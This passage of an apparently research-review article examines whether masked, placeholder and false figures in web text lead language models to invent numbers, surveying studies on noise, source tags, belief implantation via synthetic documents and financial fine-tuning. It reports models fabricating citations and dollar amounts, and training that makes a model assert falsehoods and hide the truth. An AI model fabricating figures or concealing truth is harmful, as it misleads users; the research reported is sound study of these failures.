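α × (*R* − 1) / *R*

The constructed market example has an α of 0.7 and the equivalent of 100 possible answers, which gives 69.3%. Deleting the masks raises α to 1 and the result to 99%. The bound would not constrain anything for a training set of only 1,000 sentences, but this calibrated model can be calculated for a set of any size.

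The model also abstains with probability 1 − α on questions whose answers it has learned, because its abstention rate depends on how often the training text omits the number, not on whether it has learned the answer. In the market example, it would withhold 30% of the figures it has learned and make up 70% of those it hasn't.

For the same reason, masks at realistic rates can reduce false numbers but can't remove most of them. In the market example, about 90% of the sentences would need masks to bring wrong numbers below 10%. In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues reject the more general idea that removing errors from training text and adding abstentions would resolve most hallucinations.

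A developer could also decide that "valued at US$ million" is nonsense and count it as an error. Kalai and colleagues allow for nonsense in a variant of the theorem, but they assume that the training text contains none, so the variant wouldn't apply to a training set with masked pages.

### What the bounds leave out

Both theorems assume that the training text is true. Kalai and Vempala write that they could drop this assumption and get the same results with extra notation. Their bound would still concern statements absent from the training text, so false statements the model had memorised would need to be counted separately. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some of the errors that base models copy from false text, such as common misconceptions.

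An invented figure that appears only once in the training text raises the singleton rate. By the reasoning behind the theorem, this should make a calibrated model slightly more likely to produce numbers it has never seen. An invented salary that thousands of websites have copied is easier to memorise, but it doesn't raise the singleton rate.

Real market figures are also less arbitrary than the theorems assume. Kalai and Vempala require that, on average, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. But a reader who has never seen the size of the signal peptide market can still guess that it is closer to US$400 million than to US$400 trillion. Some figures can be calculated exactly from others. For example, the 2022 value and the growth rate give the 2029 forecast for baijiu. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) restates the distinction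 between such systematic facts, which follow from rules, and arbitrary ones, which a model has to observe.

*Innovation* (2026) examines how much the bound depends on these assumptions. Kalai and Vempala's weaker version of the bound assumes that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but not that they are equally likely to appear in text. That version gives no useful bound once the number of documents exceeds roughly the number of unseen statements divided by the number of facts. *Innovation* also separates the claim that a calibrated model must sometimes make false statements from the claim about how often it does so. For market figures, the first claim is safer than any particular percentage.

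The singleton rate doesn't explain every false statement about arbitrary facts. Models have often invented book and article titles, even though real titles usually appear in many places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may be too small to store all the real ones. For the same reason, a model could misstate a market size that dozens of websites report correctly.

The bounds also treat all errors alike. If the true growth rate is 5.2%, answers of 5.3% and 53% count as equally wrong. A vague answer such as "a few hundred million dollars" could be both true and useful, but the theory has no separate category for it.

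The bounds apply to calibrated base models and don't make false statements inevitable in a finished assistant. In OpenAI's summary, Kalai and colleagues stress that models can abstain when they are uncertain. A program with a fixed database of answers could say "I don't know" to everything else and never invent a fact. Such a program would be badly calibrated to ordinary text, so developers have to teach abstention after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests at that stage tend to reward guessing instead.

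### Whether a mask means that nobody knows

A seller who writes "xx%" in place of a growth rate usually knows the figure and wants to charge for it. A model that copies the mask has learned how sales pages withhold information, which is different from learning to recognise what it doesn't know. It might write "xx%" even for a famous market whose growth rate is in its training text, because the request looks like a sales page.

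On the other reading, what matters is what the reader can know. Someone who has only the free page doesn't know the growth rate, even if the seller does, and neither does a model trained on that page. The mask is then an example of a sentence that reaches the place for a number and continues without one. Such examples may be rare in finished prose, because writers who lack a figure usually leave out the whole sentence. Kalai and Vempala similarly note in a footnote that a model is unlikely to break off and write "I have no idea" if its training text has no such retractions.

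Which reading matters more depends on which figures sellers mask. Suppose they mask 10% of the figures that are free elsewhere and 80% of those that aren't. A model that can recognise an obscure market could then learn to write a mask for 80% of the figures it hasn't seen. If its guesses for the rest are right 1% of the time, about 20% of its outputs for unseen figures would be wrong numbers. If sellers instead mask 30% of both groups, a mask doesn't indicate whether the model could have learned the figure elsewhere, and about 69% of those outputs would be wrong numbers.

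No published count shows which case is closer to reality. Sellers have a reason to hide figures that customers can't find for free, which would favour the useful pattern. But they also use the same template for many products, which would spread the masks evenly across well-known and obscure markets.

A developer could replace each mask with a statement such as "this page does not give the growth rate". That is true whether or not the seller knows the figure, and it would give the model a clearer way to leave a number out. But with next-token training alone, the model would still learn to use the statement as often as it appears in the pages, including for growth rates the model has learned from other pages.

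## Whether models keep dummy text apart from real text

According to the mixture formula, defective text doesn't change a model's other predictions if the words before it show that it is defective. Experiments largely confirm this for gibberish, but they also show that a model can learn false statements in ordinary prose as fact, even when every document begins with a warning that it is false.

### Random noise

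Ru and colleagues trained models with the same design and size as the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on OpenWebText, a collection of about eight billion tokens. They added random tokens at rates of 1%, 5% and 20% to imitate what a tokenizer produces from garbled web pages. With 20% noise, the loss on clean text rose by only about 1%.

Part of that increase arose because all the models trained for the same number of steps, so those with noise in their data trained on less clean text. The gap shrank when Ru and colleagues compared models that had trained on equal amounts of clean text.

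Their explanation assumes that clean and noisy texts never begin the same way. This is reasonable for gibberish, because a few tokens are enough to tell the two apart. GPT-2's tokenizer has about 50,000 tokens, so each has about a 0.002% chance of coming next in random noise. If a model gives the actual next token in ordinary English a probability of 5%, that token is about 2,500 times likelier in English than in noise. If 5% of texts are noise, the odds that a new text is noise start at 1 to 19. They fall to about 1 to 48,000 after one ordinary token and 1 to 120 million after two.

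Ru and colleagues use the same argument to explain why one model can learn both English and French. Text in one language rarely looks like text in the other, so the two hardly interfere.

Masked and dummy figures break the assumption, because the same words can come before a mask, a real figure or an invented one. The odds of each therefore stay about the same however long the sentence gets.

A small rise in average loss could also hide much worse predictions of figures, because figures make up so little of the text. Suppose one token in 1,000 belongs to a market figure, and false figures double the loss on those tokens from 3 to 6. If the loss on all other tokens stays at 3, the average rises by only 0.1%, to 3.003.

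Ru and colleagues also tested whether noise made the models less useful for other tasks. They left each model unchanged and trained small classifiers on its internal features for four tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Noise in the training text | Linear classifier | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.16 | 71.02 |
| 1%, evenly spread | 71.28 | 71.55 |
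| 5%, evenly spread | 71.13 | 70.93 |
| 20%, evenly spread | 71.26 | 71.26 |
| Clustered | 69.78 | 71.08 |

Evenly spread noise made no consistent difference. Clustered noise, which used mostly a narrow band of about 2,000 tokens, caused the only clear drop, of about 1.4 points, and only with the simpler classifier. Yet the model trained on clustered noise had a lower loss on clean text than the one trained on the same amount of evenly spread noise, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that a model is unharmed. However, models trained with noise predicted text from Wikipedia and scientific papers better than the model trained without it.

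### Noise that makes training fail

Larger models can be more fragile. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) inserted random tokens between the ordinary tokens of documents and trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters. They repeated each set-up with 20 random starting points. They counted a run as diverged if its loss rose well above its lowest point and stayed there for at least 600 steps. None of the runs on clean text diverged.

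Noise did more harm when it came from a small set of tokens. Noise drawn from five tokens caused more failures than noise drawn from 50,000, and whether those five were very common or never appeared in the clean text made little difference. Zhang and colleagues point out that real noise often has a small vocabulary. Hash codes, for example, which software uses to identify files, contain only digits and a few letters. Ru and colleagues, who found milder effects, used noise drawn from the tokenizer's whole vocabulary.

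With five noise tokens, a model with 540 million parameters never diverged at 30% noise and always diverged at 70%. Models with more layers were more sensitive. One with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs at 5% noise.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a remedy called QK-layernorm, which limits the size of certain values in the model's attention mechanism, the part that relates each token to earlier ones. It prevented every failure in the 540-million-parameter model, even at 70% noise, but clean data still gave the lowest loss.

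Digits also form a small vocabulary, so a long list of scrambled prices resembles the most harmful noise in that respect. But scrambled prices probably make up far less than 5% of any filtered collection, and they appear where a model would predict digits anyway. Developers can easily notice a failed training run, stop it and clean the data, but a false price doesn't alert them to a problem.

In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare models for noise. Before ordinary pretraining, they trained each model for 500 steps on artificial sequences from 1,000 small neural networks with random settings. These sequences look like noise but contain patterns, because each token depends on earlier ones. They then pretrained the models on web text in which random tokens replaced some passages.

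At 15% noise, a prepared model with one billion parameters used 49% fewer tokens of web text than an unprepared one to reach the same loss. In smaller models, preparation also helped when Guo and colleagues shuffled tokens or corrupted shorter stretches, and when they used a naturally noisy part of FineWeb. Preparation with purely random tokens barely helped.

As pretraining went on, the prepared models relied less and less on corrupted tokens to predict other corrupted tokens. That should help with a page of gibberish, but probably not with a dummy salary in a well-formed table, where the neighbouring tokens are ordinary words.

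### Junk facts and source markers

Some junk has the same form as useful text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) studied this case in *Physics of Language Models* by training small GPT-2 models on artificial biographies and measuring how many bits of biographical information each could store per parameter.

One eighth of the training tokens were useful data, biographies of people who each appeared 100 times. The other seven eighths were biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million people, so large that hardly anyone in it appeared twice. These biographies served as junk because a model can't learn much about a person from a single appearance.

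Without junk, the models stored about one bit per parameter after each person had appeared 100 times. With junk, they stored as little as one-twentieth as much about the useful group, although its members appeared just as often. Even when each member appeared 300 times, the models stored only a third as much as they had with 100 appearances and no junk.

Allen-Zhu and Li then put a special token at the start of every useful biography. When each of these biographies appeared 100 times in training, capacity fell by half instead of 20-fold, and at 300 appearances it matched the level without junk. The models learned from the training text alone that the token marked biographies worth storing.

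When the junk repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, the models stored as much about the useful group as they did without the junk.

Dummy figures include examples similar to both kinds of junk. Random ages in medical notes resemble the large pool, because each one is new and can't help predict the next. Tiger Nixon's salary resembles the small pool, since a model can store it once and predict every copy. The experiment measured how much useful knowledge the junk displaced, but not whether the models repeated the junk.

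Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a domain name, such as wikipedia.org, could replace the special token. A domain is a weaker signal, because their token appeared on all the useful text and none of the junk, while a single site can mix real figures with masked or invented ones. The sales site with the masked signal peptide page also has the completed baijiu page, and the invented salary can appear on the website of a company whose other figures are correct.

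### Learning which sources to trust

A marker can also affect how readily a model takes a statement as true. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this by replacing the names of famous people with random aliases and using short definitions to link each alias to a person. In the definition "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", for example, "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag that stands for the source.

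The training had two stages. In the first, the model received definitions of aliases, each marked with one of two tags, along with questions and answers about those aliases. The answers always agreed with the definitions under one tag and always contradicted those under the other. In the second stage, the model received new definitions under each tag, but no questions about the new aliases. If it had learned nothing about the tags' reliability, it should have used both sets of definitions equally.

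The model made more use of definitions with the reliable tag. The difference was small but significant in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. It first became noticeable at one billion parameters and increased with model size. It also increased when the tag more accurately indicated whether a definition was right.

The separation was far from complete. In the first stage, the model partly absorbed definitions with the unreliable tag, even though they made its answers slightly worse. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly who an alias stood for, the gap between the two tags widened. But the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers couldn't explain this result, and it disappeared when they combined the two stages.

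A model can learn that a source is unreliable only if other text contradicts the source. This may happen often with popular subjects. If a site gives the wrong capital for several countries, thousands of other pages disagree with it. But there may be only one free page with a figure for the signal peptide market, in which case next-token training gives the model nothing to compare that figure with.

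### Web addresses in the training text

Most extraction programs leave a page's address out of the training text. Since 2025, several groups have tested the effect of including it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes placing the address in front of each document, then leaving it out near the end of training so that the finished model can work without it. This sped up pretraining by as much as 33%. The paper doesn't establish why.

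Only some kinds of information about a source help a model learn. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained on 60 billion tokens with web addresses matched one trained on 100 billion tokens without them. Topic labels and quality scores didn't have this benefit. But *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores did speed up training if they were fine-grained enough. Using addresses and scores together made the model learn faster at first but didn't improve its final performance.

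Addresses matter most when two pages give different answers and both are right. *MAPLE* (2026) examines questions whose answers depend on place, using models trained on news. Keeping source information in the training text gave a modest but consistent benefit, beyond that of supplying it with the question. Much of the signal probably came from the address, which often reveals the country and the news outlet. *MAPLE* suggests that publication dates could help in a similar way. That would be useful for market sizes, which change every year, but the idea remains untested.

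*KoCo* (2026) uses broader descriptions of a text's source and the kind of knowledge it contains. Training converged about 30% faster. The model also scored significantly higher on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, when it was given the description of a reliable source. The TruthfulQA result is the most relevant of these to false text, because misconceptions are false statements that many web pages repeat. An obscure market size is different, because there may be no widely repeated true answer for the model to favour.

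Source information can also make models worse. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested this on artificial languages whose hidden rules the researchers knew. Models trained with source information were worse at inferring those rules from a short prompt. With longer prompts they caught up, and then did better on the task itself. Someone who asks a chatbot for the size of a market usually writes one short sentence, which is closer to the prompts where source information hurt.

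Developers have already used this method to train a large model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model that uses 11 billion parameters for each token. Its developers put the content type, language, domain and source in front of each training text to make training more efficient. The description of the method reports no test of whether the model confines false figures to the sources they came from.

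### Documents labelled false

A page can also carry a warning that its contents are invented. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested such warnings in *Believe It or Not*, a study on teaching models false facts. They had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all supported one false claim. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a Meta model that had already been through post-training, on these documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

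One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Another was that in 2022 Kansas voters narrowly approved a constitutional amendment to remove abortion rights, when they rejected it. Slocum and colleagues measure how deeply a model believes a claim by how far it applies the claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally as it does true statements.

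Without warnings, the training worked well for most claims. The cake model used 450°F in other tasks, such as writing oven software. The Kansas model gave 52% to 48% as the vote that passed the amendment, even after an instruction stating that its recent training had included something false.

Slocum and colleagues then added a notice to the top of every document that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts. Both notices weakened belief in claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on more plausible claims. When asked, the models easily identified the documents as untrustworthy, but they still learned the contents.

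This result doesn't contradict the mixture formula, which describes prefixes that occur in the training text. In this experiment, every training document about the false claim had the notice, but the test questions didn't. The ordinary web pages presumably contained little about the Kansas vote, so nothing in the new training trained the model to keep the false result out of unlabelled text. In pretraining, a model would also see accurate reports of the vote. A label may therefore work better when the same training text contains many unlabelled pages with the true figure, though such pages may not exist for obscure markets.

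Weaker cues had even less effect. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were well known, fictional or absent, and belief stayed about the same. Their early drafts contained obvious signs of artificial text, such as "[Name Here]", but making the drafts more realistic mattered much less than making them consistent and direct. A placeholder elsewhere on a page therefore did little to stop the model from learning the page's false claim.

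The comparison with Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggests that a model learns to use a cue only when training examples show that the cue marks reliable text. Their random tags meant nothing at first, but the model learned from thousands of questions and answers which tag marked reliable text. The training gave no such evidence about the famous institutions in Slocum's documents. This explanation is tentative because the two studies also differ in model size and in how they measure belief.

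Slocum and colleagues found one kind of label that worked. They replaced the documents with example conversations, each beginning with an instruction to pretend that a list of false facts was true. When they removed the instruction after training, the model no longer gave the false claims as fact. They suggest that the training had taught it a role instead of a belief. A similar instruction at the top of ordinary documents removed belief only in the most implausible claims and partly reduced it in the rest.

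Web pages are more like the documents than the conversations. A heading such as "Sample data" labels a table as invented, but it doesn't make the table an exercise in pretending. Developers could build such conversations during post-training, but they would first have to find the dummy data.

Instructions to assert something false can have harmful side effects. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes training Qwen 3.6-27B on text with instructions to state a false fact and never admit that it is false. Measurements of the model's internal activity showed that how strongly the true fact survived this training varied by fact. The models in which it survived most strongly also showed the most misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour their developers don't want. Unlike an ordinary "Sample data" heading, the training text included instructions to conceal the truth.

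Training on false documents can also make a model worse at telling real things from invented ones in general. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked models whether things were real or fictional, including names made up for the test, such as the "Ondari River". Models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at this. Another model was trained on documents about thousands of facts, most of them false, with the relevant fact in a tag before each document, and it kept most of its ability. The tag may have helped, but this model's training also included ordinary instructions designed to preserve its normal behaviour, which the other models didn't receive.

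### Which cues work for numbers

The table lists the cues that these experiments tested, with the size of the models in the main results.

| Cue | Model size | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Text that is gibberish throughout | 124 million parameters | Noise barely changed the loss on clean text |
| Special token on all useful text | Small GPT-2 models | Prevented most of the loss of stored facts |
| Tag with a record of being right or wrong | 2.8 billion | Small difference in how much the model used new statements |
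| Notice that a document is false | 70 billion | Weakened belief only in very implausible claims |
| Instruction to pretend, in conversations | 70 billion | Prevented belief in the false claims |

Studies of web addresses are harder to fit into the table because most of them measured training speed and general test scores rather than belief in false text.

None of these experiments tested numbers separately. The questions about famous people probably included some dates, since the questions came from a database that lists births and deaths, but the main results combine all the questions. Slocum and colleagues used some numerical claims but grouped their results by plausibility. The false Kansas result belonged to a group in which warnings made little difference.

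Dummy figures would probably fall into the same group. A salary of $320,800 or a growth rate of 5.2% doesn't contradict anything a model has learned about the world, so it lacks the implausibility that made warnings effective. A direct test, which nobody seems to have published, would train two models on the same invented tables, one with the heading "Sample data" and one without, and then prompt both for the figures in an unrelated context.

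## Whether trained models fill gaps with invented numbers

A direct test of whether defective figures make models invent numbers would train several models on text that differs only in those figures. One would train on ordinary web text with its masks in place. A second would train on the same text with every masked sentence replaced by an ordinary one of the same length, to keep the amount of text equal. A third would train on text that kept its masks but had no dummy figures.

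The researchers would then ask each model for quantities that no training page contained, such as the market size of a fictional chemical. They would count how often it produced a number, a mask or a statement that it had no figure, and record the probability it assigned to its numbers. If training on masks makes a model less likely to invent numbers, the model trained without them should invent the most. The model trained without dummy figures should invent the fewest if training on those figures makes invention more likely.

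No such study seems to exist. Landes and colleagues compared tags with surrogates in an experiment on medical notes, but they didn't measure invented answers. The other evidence comes from experiments that changed something else in training, and from errors that people have traced to web text.

### Fine-tuning on financial text

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tested whether extra training on financial text makes a model invent amounts of money. They started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a model with seven billion parameters that could already follow instructions, and built three sets of training examples:

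- about 1,000 language tasks, such as summarising an earnings report or listing a company's risks
- about 500 questions and answers on accounting and finance
- about 2,000 calculations, such as growth rates and profit margins

Li and Liu trained one version of the model only on the language tasks and another on all three sets. They used QLoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small number of added ones.

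Each version then summarised the same 160 synthetic texts and 80 excerpts from 10-Ks, the annual reports that US-listed companies must file. Half of the 240 texts contained absolute figures, such as revenue in dollars. The other half had none, though they could include percentages.

Li and Liu divide fabrications into three levels by how hard they are to detect. Overt fabrications are amounts with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion". Covert but explicit ones are bare quantities, such as "3.3 billion". Implicit ones contain no amount but still make a claim about quantities, such as "maintained stable debt levels".

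The table shows the percentage of summaries with an overt fabrication.

| Texts to summarise | Original model | Trained on language tasks | Trained on all three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no absolute figures (80) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10-K excerpts, no absolute figures (40) | 2.5 | 90 | 70 |
| Synthetic, with figures (80) | 0 | 58.8 | 95 |
| 10-K excerpts, with figures (40) | 35 | 90 | 85 |
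| All texts (240) | 5.4 | 82.5 | 90.8 |

The original model's 35% rate on 10-K excerpts with figures is misleading, because the pattern-matching program used for counting flagged amounts that the model had copied correctly from the source. The same fault may have inflated the other versions' rates on texts with figures.

Results are clearer for texts without absolute figures, because any amount in the summary must be invented. The original model invented an amount in 1 of 120 summaries (0.8%). The rate was 96.7% after training on the language tasks and 90% after training on all three sets. Two people labelled a sample of the summaries and agreed completely on which ones contained overt fabrications.

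The rate of bare quantities also rose, from 3.3% to 34.6% and 45.8%. These rates are probably too low, because the program missed nearly half of the cases that both people marked. The original model had the highest rate of implicit claims, 17.9%, but mainly because the program flagged faithful paraphrases.

One 10-K excerpt stated that Nvidia's data centre revenue had grown by 142%, and gave no amounts. The original model repeated the 142%. The version trained on language tasks wrote that the company had revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and an operating cash flow of USD 1038 million. It had learned to imitate the form of a financial summary without staying faithful to the source text. On a separate set of tasks, its average score for summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6 out of 5, while its score for listing key points rose from 3.8 to 4.9.

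The same amounts appeared repeatedly in summaries of unrelated texts. The version trained on language tasks included "USD 3.3 billion" in 37% of its summaries, and the version trained on all three sets included "USD 1011 million" in 50%. The original model never produced either amount. Li and Liu call this "template injection" and suggest that the models memorised standard values and inserted them regardless of the source.

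They haven't traced these values to particular training examples, though, and the way the models generated text could also explain them. Each version always output the most likely next token, so a model with no information about a company's revenue would tend to produce the same digits every time. With random sampling, the invented amounts might have varied from one summary to the next and been harder to notice.

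The version trained on all three sets had 3.5 times as many examples as the one trained on language tasks alone. To check whether this mattered, Li and Liu trained a control version on 3,500 language tasks. The control made overt fabrications in 64.6% of its summaries, compared with 90.8% for the version trained on all three sets, so they conclude that the content of the added examples raised the rate, not their number.

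This control is weaker than it looks, because the control version repeated a sentence until it reached the length limit in all 27 synthetic texts sampled. That left less room for invented amounts. Li and Liu acknowledge that the repetition lowered the control's rate, but they still treat the 26-point gap between the control and the version trained on all three sets as sound, even though the gap depends on that same 64.6% rate.

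They also conclude that training on calculations makes fabrication worse. According to the table, the fabrication rate rose only for synthetic texts that contained figures, and stayed the same or fell for the other three groups. Training on calculations alone did improve arithmetic. On 50 problems, the share of answers within 1% of the correct value rose from 0% to 32%.

The experiment is also limited because it used one small model from an older generation and a few thousand synthetic examples. The paper's numbers are inconsistent too. Its abstract gives 98% for the version trained on all three sets, but its tables give 90.8%. It gives 5.4% for the original model, but the corresponding count, 15 of 240 summaries, is 6.3%. These discrepancies are small compared with the rise after fine-tuning.

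The study offers good evidence that training text can make models habitually fill number slots. A thousand examples were enough to train a previously restrained model to treat revenue and cash flow as required parts of a summary. Li and Liu didn't test whether adding examples that omit amounts missing from the source would have the opposite effect, but they propose this for future work. They also didn't measure the models' confidence, so the results concern fabrication and not calibration.

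The results also do not carry over easily to pretraining. Fine-tuning comes at the end of training and covers a narrow range of text, so a thousand examples can influence the model much more than a thousand market report pages would among the billions of pages in a pretraining collection.

### From digit counts to generated digits

Pretraining text may also influence which digits a model writes. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, analysed Olmo-Mix-1124, a 22.4-terabyte collection for training open models. Its digit frequencies closely matched Benford's law, under which the probability that a number begins with the digit *d* is

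P(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

The researchers then tested six open models on seven kinds of mathematics problem. They chose the problems so that all ten digits were equally common in the correct answers. An unbiased model should therefore write each digit about 10% of the time, but all the models wrote too many small digits, especially 1. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1s often made up more than 12% of the digits.

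The bias toward small digits was stronger when the models made mistakes. Shao and colleagues found that the first wrong digits in Mistral-7B's incorrect answers closely followed Benford's law. In another test, they asked a Llama model to double the last number in a list. The model was more accurate when that number consisted of small digits. When a list ended in 1.81 and 8.26, for example, the model took 1.81 as the last number.

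To find where the bias arises, the researchers used the logit lens, a method that turns a model's internal state after each layer into a prediction of the next token. When the digits 1, 3 and 6 were equally likely partway through the model, 1 became the most likely in the final layers. The feed-forward networks in those layers, which process each token separately and store much of the model's factual knowledge, contributed most to this shift.

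Shao and colleagues scored how strongly each neuron in these networks favoured each digit, then added up the scores for each digit. The totals correlated at 0.949 with the digit frequencies in the training collection. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because it compares only ten digits, and any two measures that decline from small digits to large ones will correlate strongly. The collection was also made for the Olmo models, while most of the models in the internal analysis came from developers who haven't published their training text.

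The researchers also tried to reduce the bias. Whenever a model was about to write a digit, they switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured 1. On problems about roots, the share of 1s in Mistral-7B's answers fell from 21.6% to 10.7%. Some wrong answers became right. For example, the answer to 366*k* + 9029 = 14885 changed from 161 to 16.

Overall accuracy barely changed across four models and four kinds of problem, with effects ranging from a loss of 1.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.3. For Qwen2.5-7B on linear equations, the method corrected 5.05% of all answers but raised accuracy by only 0.68 points, so it must have changed about 4.4% of all answers from right to wrong.

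Switching off the neurons shows that they affect the digits a model writes, but not that their preferences came from the training text. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that proving this would require controlled changes to the text during training. The theory of next-token training does predict a link between the text and the preferences.

If the link is real, it concerns patterns across the entire collection. A few thousand scrambled price tables couldn't noticeably change the digit frequencies in 22 terabytes of text, so any harm they cause would have to be in narrower contexts, such as pages about the same products.

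A bias towards common digits could also make invented figures more convincing. Accountants use Benford's law to look for made-up numbers, and invented figures that follow the law would pass that check. Seven of the eight recurring dollar amounts that Li and Liu list begin with 1, far more than the law predicts. This pattern is only suggestive, because their small training sets may have favoured such amounts.

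### Nonsense that became knowledge

Placeholder text caused errors in language software long before chatbots. Krebs on Security (2014), a blog by the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that Google Translate turned "lorem ipsum" into "China". The capitalized "Lorem Ipsum" became "NATO", and "consectetur Sit Sit Dolor" became "Russia May Be Suffering". The people who discovered this wondered whether someone was using the filler to send secret messages.

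The results probably came from mismatched training text. At the time, Google Translate learned by comparing documents that people had already translated and looking for phrases that tended to occur together. A Google spokesman blamed a bug that matched lorem ipsum with unrelated English text. Several of the blog's readers suggested that this might happen when a company finishes the English version of its website but leaves filler on the version in another language, and the software treats the two as translations of each other.

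In August 2014 Google changed the system to leave "lorem" untranslated. The false link remained in the other direction for a while. Krebs reported that "China" still became "Lorem ipsum dolor" when translated from English into Latin.

In this case, software learned to replace a placeholder with specific content that had no basis in it. However, a translation program must produce some translation, and there were few genuine Latin texts to outweigh the filler. A language model asked about an obscure market, by contrast, could leave the number out.

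A more recent example is the meaningless but technical-sounding phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". In February 2025 the website Retraction Watch reported that it may have come from a 1959 paper on bacterial cell walls, according to Gizmodo. The software that digitised the paper apparently read straight across its two columns, joining "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the other. The phrase later appeared in two Iranian papers, probably as a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

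In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025) gave language models passages from the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently wrote the false phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. Witzenberger explains in Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* that this difference indicates roughly when the error entered the models. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

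The passages came from the papers with the fault, so a model that continued them with the false phrase was correctly predicting its training text. The test doesn't show how often models use the phrase without such a prompt, but it does suggest that a single extraction error can reach several generations of models from different developers.

The same kind of error can affect numbers. When an extraction program merges the columns of a table, it may put one company's revenue next to another company's name. People noticed "vegetative electron microscopy" because it makes no sense to a biologist, but a misplaced revenue figure would look like any other fact. It would also be harder to remove, because no keyword identifies a wrong number. Snoswell and colleagues point out that a keyword filter could catch "vegetative electron microscopy", though it would also delete articles about the error.

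### Copied masks and filled slots in chatbot text

Chatbots sometimes write placeholders themselves. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing lists examples that editors have found on the site. Some messages end with "[Your Name]", and some citations have "2025-XX-XX" as the access date or "INSERT_SOURCE_URL_30" as the web address. A citation from December 2025 gives its source's date as "2022-11-XX", leaving out only the day.

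Such a mask can be the most accurate answer available. A chatbot cannot know what day an editor opened a web page, so "XX" is better than an invented date. The editor then made the mistake of publishing the text without filling in the blank.

It's also unclear from these examples where chatbots learned to write masks. They may have learned from masked web pages, or from letter templates with "[Your Name]", which are common and useful and which developers may include in post-training. Other leftovers come from the software around the model. The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors* mentions "turn0search0", a code that ChatGPT sometimes leaves behind when it tries to add a link.

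The advice page also gives examples of a chatbot filling slots with invented details. In a passage about Ohm's law, ChatGPT cited two journal articles that don't exist and gave them volume numbers, page numbers and DOIs, the codes that identify articles online. The DOIs belonged to other articles, and one of the listed authors had died more than 30 years before the article's supposed publication date.

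Placeholders are much easier to find than invented details. The advice page links to a search that finds every date of the form "2025-XX-XX" on Wikipedia, but somebody has to follow the DOI or look for the title to expose an invented article. ISBNs contain a check digit, which catches some of the invented ones. A market size has nothing similar, so someone has to find the correct figure, which may be for sale or may not exist.

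Any list of known errors is therefore likely to contain too many copied masks relative to invented figures. Wikipedia's examples show that chatbots produce both, but not which is more common.

Chatbots can also state in words that information is missing. According to the advice page, chatbots with web search in 2024 and 2025 often wrote that details were not widely documented, then guessed what they might be. For example, a March 2025 edit to the article on the mountain Studniční hora includes a statement that information about its animals is "limited in the provided search results", followed by what the mountain "likely supports". The claim that information is missing can also be wrong, because the chatbot may have failed to find it.

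### Other explanations for invented figures

Models would probably invent some figures even if every number on the web were present and correct. The singleton bound implies this for rare facts, and an experiment with artificial biographies shows how it can happen during training. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave each imaginary person a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a subject, an employer and a home city. Every biography stated all six, so no values were missing from the training data.

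The models learned in three phases. They quickly learned how common each value was, such as the share of people born in Shanghai, but nothing about individuals. Their performance then reached a plateau, which lasted longer when there were more people to learn about. Finally, they began to learn which facts belonged to which person.

As soon as the models entered the final phase, they also became overconfident about people who were not in the training text. The best prediction for a stranger is the overall distribution, which the models had learned in the first phase. If 2% of people were born in Shanghai, the models should assign a 2% probability to a stranger having been born there. But once they had learned to link names with birthplaces, they put too much probability on particular places.

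This overconfidence about unfamiliar names arose after training on complete biographies, without masks, dummy figures or false statements. The people in the training text appeared repeatedly, so the models also had enough examples of the facts they had to learn. The experiment would be easy to extend by leaving some slots in the biographies empty and testing whether the models then became more cautious about people they hadn't seen in training.

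Zucchet and colleagues also found it hard to add new people afterwards, because fine-tuning on them quickly damaged what the models had learned about the original ones. A developer who tries to correct false figures through further training could run into the same problem.

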